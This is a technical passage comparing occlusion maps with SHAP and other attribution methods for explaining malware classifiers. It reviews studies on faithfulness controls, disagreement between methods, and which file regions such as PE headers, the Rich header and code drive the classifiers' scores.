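Infidelity, another measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, is the squared difference between the sum of the hidden windows' attributions and the actual drop in score, averaged over many sets of hidden windows. The choice of sets can determine which method has the lower infidelity. Occlusion has no error when each set is a single window. Hiding windows 2 and 3 together lowers the score by 3.0, while their SHAP values add up to 3.0 and their single-window drops to 0.4. Hiding windows 2 and 4 together lowers it by 2.0, while their SHAP values add up to 2.6 and their single-window drops to 2.0.

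Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that popular measures of faithfulness correlate weakly with one another, so the best method by one measure can be the worst by another. Reporting several measures is safer than selecting one.

### Controls

A large drop in the classifier's score after hiding the top-ranked windows is evidence that those windows matter only if hiding other windows lowers the score less. The first control is to hide the same number of random windows of the same size, and to repeat this several times. The random windows should contain about as much real data as the top-ranked ones, because hiding filler usually changes the score little and can make the top-ranked windows look more important than they are.

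The second control hides the lowest-ranked windows. If the ranking is by signed value, those at the bottom are evidence for the harmless class, and hiding them should raise the malware score. To test whether a method identifies irrelevant regions, the control has to hide the windows with values closest to zero instead.

Overlapping windows can exaggerate the agreement between two maps. With a stride of half a window, neighbouring windows share half their bytes, so one important region can fill several places in the top ten. Two maps that agree only on that region may then appear to agree on four windows. Non-overlapping windows avoid this double counting. If the windows have to overlap, the analyst can keep only the strongest window in each cluster before calculating the top-*k* overlap.

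Important windows often lie side by side even when the windows don't overlap, so a random baseline that scatters them is too weak. A better baseline shifts the whole SHAP map along the file by a random number of windows, wrapping the end round to the start, and recalculates the agreement with the occlusion map. Repeating this many times shows how much agreement two equally clustered but unrelated maps would have.

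### Experiments on security classifiers

No published study appears to compare a sliding-window occlusion map with SHAP values on a classifier that reads raw bytes. The closest evidence comes from a network that reads program instructions and from networks that classify files converted to images.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compares six attribution methods on four systems. The methods include SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, but not occlusion maps. Two of the systems detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files and one detects vulnerable source code. The methods' top ten features differed considerably, and for the source-code system every method produced a different list.

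The most relevant of the four is a convolutional network that reads the bytecode of Android apps, with up to about 520,000 instructions as features. Warnecke and colleagues replaced the top-ranked instructions with ones that do nothing and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Integrated gradients did best, at 0.499, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network, scored 0.504. SHAP scored 0.966, so replacing the instructions it ranked highest barely affected the classifier.

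That result is weak evidence about Shapley values, because the estimates were extremely noisy. When Warnecke and colleagues ran SHAP three times on the same apps, the lists of the top 50 instructions overlapped by an average of 0.007, or less than one instruction. The deletion test therefore mostly measured the effect of deleting instructions in an arbitrary order. For malicious PDFs, with only 135 features, the top ten overlapped by 0.411 between runs, which is still low. Grouping a file into a few hundred windows should reduce this error, but the estimate still needs to be repeated.

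SHAP sometimes returned only zeros for harmless apps. Warnecke and colleagues explain that the random changes rarely caused the classifier to label a harmless app as malicious. For one Android system, only 31% of the harmless apps had at least 5% of their altered copies assigned to the opposite class. This is another reason to compare logits, which can change even when the class does not.

Brosolo and colleagues used occlusion maps, SHAP and HiResCAM on files drawn as images. HiResCAM makes a heatmap from the activations and gradients of a network's last convolutional layer. They averaged the maps within each of 15 malware families and compared them by eye, without calculating a measure of agreement.

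The three methods highlighted specific areas for four families. For six others they gave only broad patterns, usually at the top and bottom of the image, and SHAP sometimes marked only one of the two areas that HiResCAM marked. For WBNA, a worm, HiResCAM also highlighted regions that the other two methods did not. None of the methods found a pattern for the Lamer family, although the network classified it well. Brosolo and colleagues conclude that the network uses different areas in different Lamer files. Averaging across files would hide those differences, so maps of individual files would test this conclusion better.

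Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, both dated June 2026, also study image classifiers and add quantitative results. De Jonge (2026), in *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, trained a ResNet-18 network to sort files into 14 classes, 12 of malware and two of harmless programs. De Jonge then mapped the results of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM (a close relative of HiResCAM) back to named file sections, ranked the sections for each family, and hid the top one to five in the test images.

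Accuracy on intact images was 99.93%. Hiding the top-ranked section lowered it to 62.92% with SHAP's ranking and 76.96% with Grad-CAM's. Hiding the top two sections lowered accuracy more with Grad-CAM's ranking, to 38.55%, than with SHAP's. With three sections hidden, accuracy was below 50% for all the methods. Hiding randomly ranked sections had a smaller effect, and filling the hidden sections with noise instead of zeros gave similar results.

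The control, in which de Jonge hid the lowest-ranked sections, gave less favourable results. Accuracy stayed above 99.8% with two sections hidden, but with three hidden it fell to 64.3% for Grad-CAM, about eight percentage points below the random baseline. Some sections that Grad-CAM ranked low were therefore important. Accuracy was higher with SHAP's ranking, at 85.7% even with five sections hidden.

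Sections differ in size, so a method could do well in the occlusion test simply by choosing large ones. De Jonge found only weak average correlations between a section's score and its size, 0.125 for SHAP and 0.097 for Grad-CAM. This makes size a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the top three sections could still have been large. A random baseline that hides the same number of bytes would show whether size explains the result.

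The average rank correlations between the methods were high, from 0.909 to 0.951, but for Linux programs, only three of Grad-CAM's top ten sections were also in SHAP's top ten. All the methods ranked the same nine sections last, which raises the correlations without showing agreement on the important sections. Many small sections also share a row of the image, so the mapping cannot separate them. Five of Grad-CAM's top ten sections had the same SHAP score, 0.159.

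The experiment tests rankings by deletion but does not meet the conditions for comparing values. The SHAP calculation filled the hidden areas by extending the surrounding image, while the occlusion test used zeros or noise. De Jonge also kept only SHAP's positive values and measured accuracy instead of logits. The results support the claim that the highlighted sections matter to this network, but the differences between the methods could come from any of these choices.

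*Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision* (Cardeira, 2026) shows how an occlusion test can mislead. One network in the study classified images in which each pixel represents the randomness of a stretch of the file. For programs compressed with ZIP, blacking out the top row of the image's 224 rows lowered accuracy from 100% to 52%, and blacking out four rows lowered it to 7%, the rate of random guessing. But the ZIP header affects at most two pixels, too few to identify a malware family.

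Compressed files produce almost uniformly bright images, so a black band at the top was unlike anything in the training data. Cardeira therefore cut off the bottom ten rows, enlarged the images to their original size and trained a new network, which reached 99.8% on the ZIP files. This shows that a network can classify ZIP files without the bottom rows, but not that the original network did not use them. Cardeira did not repeat the test for the top rows, where the loss was steepest. Given the size of the header, the unfamiliar input is still the most plausible explanation for that loss.

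HiResCAM and occlusion disagreed on another of Cardeira's networks, which used ordinary grey images. For programs packed with UPX, HiResCAM highlighted the bottom of the image, but hiding the bottom 32 rows reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. The rest of the image may have been enough to classify these programs, or accuracy may have been too coarse a measure to show a smaller effect. Logits for the same images could have distinguished the two explanations.

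Both theses describe 10,010 disabled files from the same supervisor, in the same 14 classes. Cardeira found that every unpacked file had a near-copy in another part of the data, and that file size alone was enough to identify the class. De Jonge's roughly 1,500 test files therefore probably amount to far fewer independent cases.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree outside security too. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several attribution methods for the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. The team then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on tabular, text and image data.

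For a neural network that predicted the risk of reoffending from seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several cases. On news texts, most pairs gave the same rank to less than 10% of their top 11 words. For images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 on large segments, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001 on single pixels. Larger features may make agreement easier, but LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feature size.

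The top-*k* results for the seven-feature data also need caution. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features, and any two sets of five out of seven share at least three. Two random sets would overlap by 71% on average.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

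Later work disputes how worrying disagreement between attribution methods is. Sarpong and Commey reply that many of the compared methods calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". They also cite a theorem that no attribution method can have all of a certain small set of desirable properties. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model and calls for tools that help users investigate it. Herbinger and colleagues try to remove the disagreement by dividing the data into regions where features interact less or depend less on each other.

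Their simplest example contains the term 3 × x₁ × x₂, where x₂ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Averaged over all the data, the effect of x₁ on its own is zero, while its effect with x₂ known is 3 × x₁ × x₂. Within the region where x₂ is 1, both effects are 3 × x₁. A comparable step for malware would be to use separate background files for packed and unpacked programs, but this would not help with redundant regions in a single file.

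These replies are convincing for methods with different settings, but disagreement can still mislead an analyst who sees only one map and doesn't know the settings behind it. Even occlusion maps can disagree with each other. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) explained a network that detects floods in radar images, and some of their maps contradicted each other when they varied the size, shape and overlap of the hidden areas and used five kinds of fill.

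### What agreement shows

If a SHAP map and an occlusion map agree under the conditions above, interactions have little net effect on each window's value. The analyst can then read a drop of 1.0 both as the effect of hiding the window and as the window's average contribution across coalitions. If separately written programs produced the two maps, their agreement also makes errors in offsets, signs or batching less likely.

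Agreement between an occlusion map and SHAP values is weak evidence that a region is important for the right reason, because both methods query the same model with parts of the input missing. If zeros in a header cause an unusual output, they do so in the occluded copy and in many of the SHAP coalitions. In Cardeira's ZIP example, SHAP with black fill could well have confirmed the false impression that the top rows identify the family. Schlegel and Hänsch also warn that explanations can agree closely and still be wrong.

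Agreement between an occlusion map and SHAP values is more informative when the two methods share fewer assumptions. If both methods rank the same windows highest whether the fill is zeros, padding or background files, the agreement is probably not due to one choice of fill. GradientSHAP adds a different kind of evidence because it does not overwrite whole windows, although its blended inputs have their own problems. Agreement between the methods cannot show whether the bytes are malicious.

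### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Most causes of disagreement predict a different result for some further query:

| What the maps show | Likely cause | Further query |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value high, drop near zero | Redundancy | Hide the window together with possible substitutes |
| Drop much larger than the SHAP value | The window's effect depends on another window | Hide both and compare the joint drop with the sum of the two drops |
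| Most windows differ by a similar amount | Different fills | Repeat the scan with SHAP's replacements |
| SHAP values change from run to run | Sampling error | Use new seeds and four times as many samples, which should halve the error |
| Two neighbours both have larger drops than SHAP values | A pattern crosses the boundary | Merge the two windows in both methods |

The first two rows assume evidence of malware. For evidence of harmlessness, the signs reverse.

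The order of the queries matters because a disagreement can be attributed to an interaction only after the other causes are ruled out. The first step is to repeat the SHAP estimate. If a window's value is 0.9 with a standard error of 0.05, an occlusion drop of 1.0 does not disagree with it. With KernelSHAP, windows that the model never reads provide another check, because their true value is zero and any other result is error. Sampling random window orders with a fixed fill always gives exactly zero for these windows, so they can't be used to measure the noise in that method.

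The next possible cause to check is the fill. Testing a different fill takes few queries because only the disputed windows need new occluded copies. If SHAP used conditional replacements, the disagreement may also come from credit it gave to bytes that the classifier ignores. Mohseni and colleagues showed that this credit can even change sign depending on the data. Overwriting such bytes has no effect on the classifier's output, whichever other parts of the file are visible.

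In the six-window example, scoring two more copies of the file identifies both interactions. Hiding windows 2 and 3 together lowers the logit by 3.0, while their separate drops total only 0.4, so they are substitutes. Hiding windows 4 and 5 together lowers it by 1.6, while their separate drops total 3.0, so each window's effect depends on the other being visible.

Changing the window size means recalculating both maps. When windows 4 and 5 are merged, the combined window has a Shapley value of 1.6 and an occlusion drop of 1.6, so the maps now agree. In a real file, this would suggest that a pattern crosses the boundary between the windows, or that the classifier uses two neighbouring structures together. If the maps still disagree after merging, the window probably interacts with bytes elsewhere in the file.

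SHAP runs that use random orders record each window's contribution with different amounts of the file already visible. Sorting a window's contributions by that amount shows where they begin to differ from its occlusion drop, and requires no extra classifier runs. If the contributions of a few windows change when particular others are present, an interaction is likely. If nearly all windows' contributions change as replacement bytes fill more of the file, the classifier may be reacting to incomplete input in general. The occlusion drops are then the safer guide to how it treats the real file, because they come from nearly intact copies.

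## What the important regions contain

An occlusion map shows which bytes the score depends on, but not whether those bytes make the program malicious. That depends on what the program does when it runs, which cannot be determined by querying the classifier. Rietveldt (2026), in *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on disabled malware that no longer contained its harmful code. On the unpacked files, the network still assigned the right class with a perfect F1 score, so it must have relied on something other than the harmful code.

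### From an offset to a structure

An analyst parses the file to find out what a region contains. The section table gives each section's position on disk, which shows whether the region lies in the headers, a named section, slack bytes or the overlay. Within the headers, a parser matches offsets to fields. For example, the checksum begins 88 bytes after the start of the PE header. If the value at offset 60 puts the PE header at byte 256, the checksum occupies bytes 344 to 347.

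For code, the offset has to be converted, because disassemblers label instructions by their address in memory:

address = image base + section's address in memory + (offset − section's position on disk)

The image base is the program's preferred load address, and the section's address is an offset from it. With an image base of 4,194,304 and a .text section at 4,096 in memory and 1,024 on disk, byte 5,000 of the file has the address 4,202,376. Disassembly should start at a known function, not at the edge of the window, because x86 instructions vary in length and starting in the middle of one produces the wrong instructions.

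Coull and Gardner used the PEFile library for parsing and BinaryNinja for disassembly. One first-layer filter responded to parts of function names such as CryptEncrypt and CryptDecrypt. Another responded to runs of push instructions, which often pass arguments to a function.

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) studied a classifier that relied heavily on what appeared to be the text string "QQSV". They found the four bytes in the .text section, where they are four instructions that push registers onto the stack, not text. Microsoft's compiler had produced the pattern.

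A window of 2,048 bytes is too coarse for the headers, which often fit into the first 1,024 bytes. If one header field adds 1.5 to the malware logit and another subtracts 0.5, hiding both lowers the logit by 1.0 and does not show either field's effect. Hiding the fields one at a time takes only a few dozen more queries.

### Headers or code

Raff and colleagues examined 224 programs and recorded which block won the max pooling for each filter. Between 58% and 61% of the winning blocks were in the PE header, and 11% to 13% were in the .text section. Each win counted equally, regardless of how much it changed the score. They also tested a network that read only the header. Its accuracy was 90.8% on the public test set, compared with 88.1% for MalConv, and 83.7% on the antivirus company's files, compared with 89.6% for MalConv. The header alone therefore contains much of the information needed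 for classification.

Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to their one-megabyte MalConv and added up the signed contributions in each part of a malicious program. The COFF and optional headers outweighed the code, though the code also had a large influence. Parts of the DOS header made both positive and negative contributions, although Windows ignores nearly all of it. They concluded that the network may have learned a spurious correlation between the class and how headers are formed. Their published breakdown appears to cover a single program, which is little evidence for a claim about the whole network.

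Coull and Gardner viewed their deeper network more favourably. In their SHAP analysis of the WannaCry worm, the important features included a checksum of zero, a missing entry for a digital signature, the import and export tables of a second program embedded in the worm, and several imported function names, such as CreateServiceA. Windows does not verify the checksum of ordinary programs, but many malicious files have an incorrect one. Some first-layer filters had detected instruction sequences, but these were not among the important features for the final score.

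The paper describes these results as "in stark contrast" to those of Demetrio and colleagues, but Coull and Gardner's slides call the contradiction partial. The slides' description fits the evidence better, because the checksum and the signature entry are both in the optional header, one of the two parts that Demetrio and colleagues found most influential. Coull and Gardner also found influential segments throughout the input, but much of the dispute is about whether header evidence is meaningful.

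Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, measured the shares on 210 malicious and 210 harmless programs. They used integrated gradients on MalConv and on the deeper design that Coull and Gardner had studied:

| Network | Files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Harmless | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% |
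| MalConv | Malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| Deeper network | Harmless | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% |
| Deeper network | Malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% |

The overlay received nothing, but most of the files were longer than MalConv's one-megabyte input, so the network could not read their overlays. Perasso and colleagues did not report the COFF and optional headers separately. The parts missing from the table received between 9% and 33% in total, so by this measure the code received more than all the remaining headers and data sections combined.

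### Why the measurements conflict

Coull and Gardner attribute their network's richer features to its depth, its pooling layers and its training data. Perasso and colleagues' results are evidence against depth as the main cause, because code received a similar share in both of their networks. Those two networks learned from the same public collection, EMBER, whereas Coull and Gardner trained theirs on a much larger, partly private one. Coull and Gardner's comparison also showed that training alone can change which features matter. In the version with dropout, a nonzero checksum became evidence that a file was harmless.

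Demetrio and Perasso both analysed a one-megabyte MalConv trained on EMBER, using integrated gradients with an empty file as the baseline, so architecture cannot explain why their results differ. The main remaining differences are the files and how the teams summed the attributions.

Suppose that 100 header bytes contribute 0.01 each, while five code bytes contribute 0.1 each and another five contribute −0.1 each. The method of summing then determines the result:

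| Method | Header | Code | Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Sum of squares | 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% |

Demetrio and colleagues used signed sums, while Perasso and colleagues used squares, which remove the signs and give a few large values more weight than many small ones. The code can therefore have the largest share in the 2025 study even if the headers have the largest net effect on the score. The signed sum is the closest of the three to an occlusion drop, because evidence for and against malware cancels in both.

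Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that longer sections contribute more to the total attribution. The DOS header and the short program that follows it usually take up about 128 bytes, or 0.012% of a one-megabyte input. For MalConv, they received 5% to 7% of the attribution, at least 400 times their share of the length. A network can thus depend mostly on code overall but be far more sensitive to each header byte than to each byte of code.

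Using an empty file as the baseline may explain some of the credit the DOS header received. Every real byte differs from that baseline, so even bytes that are identical in all Windows programs can receive credit. Coull and Gardner instead compared each file with real programs. A byte gets no credit from a comparison with a program that has the same byte at the same offset.

The high share for slack bytes in harmless files should also be interpreted with caution. All of those files came from the system folder of one Windows 11 installation and probably have similar layouts, so they may not represent harmless software in general.

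Occlusion could test these shares directly with four altered copies of each file, each with one region hidden: the DOS header, the slack bytes (using a fill other than zeros), the code or the overlay.

### Compiler traces and packed files

Mohammed and Zhang used TRUSTEE, a tool that approximates a classifier with a small decision tree. Their classifiers read extracted features instead of raw bytes. They built six datasets, each with 4,396 packed malicious programs and 4,396 harmless ones, and increased the share of packed files among the harmless programs from 0% to 100% across the datasets.

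When none of the harmless programs were packed, "QQSV" was the most important feature in four of five runs. It occurred in 3,018 harmless files and fewer than 400 malicious ones. When some of the harmless programs were packed, byte sequences from signing certificates usually ranked first, and they remained important when every file was packed. Mohammed and Zhang classify 85% to 90% of the important features as unrelated to malicious behaviour.

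The datasets contained no unpacked malware, so the study cannot show whether the classifiers would have used readable malicious code. In two of three runs of a further test on EMBER, one feature received all the importance, but it was a different feature each time. A decision tree with a single split always gives its only feature an importance of 1, so this result may reflect the tree used to approximate the classifier more than the classifier itself.

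Rietveldt tested dependence by occlusion. He trained a separate ResNet-18 network for each of 11 packing methods, overwrote groups of sections with random noise, and compared the result with hiding a random region of the same size. With intact files, the F1 score was above 0.99 for all the networks in this table:

| Files | Code hidden | Random region, same size | Data hidden | Random region, same size |
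|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Code encrypted with XOR | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Code compressed with zip or zlib | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Networks trained on encrypted or compressed code depended more on the data sections, which the packer had left unchanged. They still used encrypted code if the key was always the same. With fixed keys, hiding the code lowered the F1 score to 0.95 or 0.88, depending on the encryption method, but with random keys it lowered the score only to 0.98. Score-CAM, a heatmap method based on the network's internal activity, highlighted the compressed code even though hiding it had almost no effect.

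Each packing method had its own network, so the change happened in training, and the experiment does not show a single network relying on different regions when given a packed file. Hiding the code of unpacked files lowered the F1 score by a third, more than hiding any other group of sections, although Rietveldt describes the reliance on code as minimal. Hiding the random regions lowered the score even more, probably because a region of that size covers parts of several sections.

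Replacing bytes with noise is a weak test for the packed files, because the noise resembles the encrypted or compressed code it replaces. The 10,010 unpacked files also appear to be the collection used in the other two Delft theses, where near-copies made classification easy.

Brosolo and colleagues saw a similar change after packing malware with UPX. The regions highlighted in their HiResCAM and SHAP maps shifted from the top of the image towards the bottom, where the overlay lies. The overlay is one of the few parts of the file that UPX copies unchanged.

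### The Rich header

In several cases, Coull and Gardner found the strongest evidence of harmlessness in the Rich header. Microsoft's linker, the tool that assembles a finished program, writes this block between the DOS header and the PE header. According to *Rich Headers* (2020), the block records which build tools contributed to the program and how often. The linker has no option to leave it out, according to the documentation for LIEF, a library for parsing programs. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that other toolchains, such as Delphi and Go, do not write one.

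The linker XORs the metadata with a key, bit by bit. A metadata byte of 30 becomes 214 with a key byte of 200, but 83 with a key byte of 77. The same metadata therefore looks different from file to file, so a network can hardly learn a fixed meaning for the encoded bytes.

Coull and Gardner suggest that the network instead detects whether the Rich header is present. In the paper, they propose that it uses the location of a string directly after the Rich header. A Rich header pushes the PE header further into the file, so fields such as the checksum appear at different offsets. In the slides, they propose that the network detects fixed bytes around the metadata, such as the word "Rich" near the end of the Rich header. Either signal would indicate that the file's author probably used Microsoft's tools, which some malware authors do not use.

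Occlusion can help distinguish these explanations by testing two copies of the file, one with only the encoded metadata overwritten and the other with only the word "Rich" overwritten. If the network responds to the word, the malware score should rise for the second copy and stay about the same for the first. If it relies on the position of later structures, neither score should change much, because overwriting bytes doesn't move the ones after them. The occlusion map would then show little change at the Rich header, even though the header's presence causes the low score.

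SHAP has the same limitation, because bytes that affect the score only by shifting other bytes have a gradient of zero. GradientSHAP assigned credit to the Rich header itself, which favours the fixed-byte explanation, although the boundaries of its segments are imprecise. Coull and Gardner did not test either explanation. Testing the effect of position would require versions of the same program with and without the header, and building them with different linkers would change other parts of the program as well.

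Occlusion has a related problem when the evidence is a missing value. An empty checksum and an empty signature entry are both stored as zeros, so a scan that fills with zeros leaves them unchanged and misses two of the features that Coull and Gardner found in WannaCry. Other fills can reveal that the classifier depends on these fields, but random bytes would also create a false checksum or a pointer to a nonexistent signature.

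### Spurious correlation or useful indicator

Perasso and colleagues call a correlation spurious if expert knowledge shows that the feature involved is irrelevant to whether a file is malicious. They count correlations with the DOS header, slack bytes and overlay as spurious. They argue that these parts normally contribute nothing to what a program does, so a detector that relies on them can fail when the data change.

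Other researchers use the same parts deliberately. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) added every DOS header field, the Rich header and details of digital signatures to a standard feature set for malware detection. It also added 88 features for parsing errors and warnings, because many malicious programs have malformed structures. Brosolo and colleagues defend their network's focus on the header by pointing out that human analysts examine it too. For the Debris worm family, their network focused on an empty area just after the header that is peculiar to that family.

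The Rich header is also useful to analysts. In *Finding the Needle*, Webster, Kolosnjaji and von Pentz used its contents to identify similar malware and different build environments. Its presence alone is much weaker evidence. In *Leveraging the PE Rich Header for Static Malware Linking and Detection*, Dubyk (2019) cites Webster and colleagues in reporting that 71% of malicious PE files have one. Suppose 90% of harmless programs do too. Finding the header would then multiply the odds of malware by 0.71 / 0.90, or about 0.8, and finding none would multiply them by 0.29 / 0.10, or 2.9.

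A feature can thus be a legitimate indicator without contributing to the harm, but it has to remain informative for the files the detector will be used on. This depends on the data as well as the feature. "QQSV" separated the classes in one of Mohammed and Zhang's datasets mainly because all the malware was packed and none of the harmless software was. Certificates are easier to justify, since a valid signature links a program to a publisher. But recognising certificate bytes is not the same as verifying a signature, and *Firenze* (2022) gives the example of malware signed with certificates stolen from Nvidia.

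The best test uses files that break the usual association, such as packed harmless programs, unpacked malware and signed malware. Raff and colleagues hoped that MalConv did not equate packing with malice, because regions packed with UPX counted as evidence for both classes. In the 2018 robustness study, however, MalConv's false alarms rose sharply when harmless programs were packed with UPX, a weakness that the locations of the important regions had not revealed.

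### Conclusions about one file and about the model

In the earlier worked example, replacing the first 2,048 bytes with zeros lowered the malware logit from 3.0 to 1.2. An analyst can conclude that, with zeros as the fill, this classifier's score for this file depends on those bytes, which contain the headers. The result does not show that the headers are malicious or that the rest of the program is harmless.

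Even a region with an obvious meaning needs further inspection. CreateServiceA in an import table indicates that a program may install a Windows service, which many harmless programs also do. The name does not show whether the program ever calls the function. Coull and Gardner note that their network cannot connect an import to the code that uses it, so an analyst has to find the call in the disassembly or watch the program run.

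Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose checking explanations against known behaviours. Their protocol translates the most important features into a set of attack techniques and compares it with a reference set for the same file. Agreement is twice the number of shared techniques divided by the total size of both sets. If the features translate into three techniques, the reference set contains five and two are shared, the agreement is 4 / 8, or 0.5. Features with no behavioural meaning, such as a checksum, do not count. They have not yet published results, and they treat agreement as a sign that an explanation is plausible, not that it is correct. They want investigators to use explanations to guide inspection, not as evidence.

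Claims about the model as a whole require maps of many files. Averaging these maps by offset is misleading, because the same offset can hold different content in different programs. *SeqNet* (2022) presents an average heatmap for an entire validation set, with peaks at the beginning and end of the files. The paper suggests that the header summarises features of the whole file. But the beginning and end are also the easiest places to line up across files, so important code at varying positions could disappear in the average.

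It is better to parse each file first and then compare the drops in score for the same structure, such as the import table. Results should be reported separately for malicious and harmless files, and for packed and unpacked ones. Perasso and colleagues subtract the shares of the DOS header, slack bytes and overlay from the share of the code, and report an overall score of 0.25 for the deeper network. Their table gives about 0.41 for malicious files but only 0.05 for harmless ones, so most of the reliance on slack bytes is not visible in the overall score.
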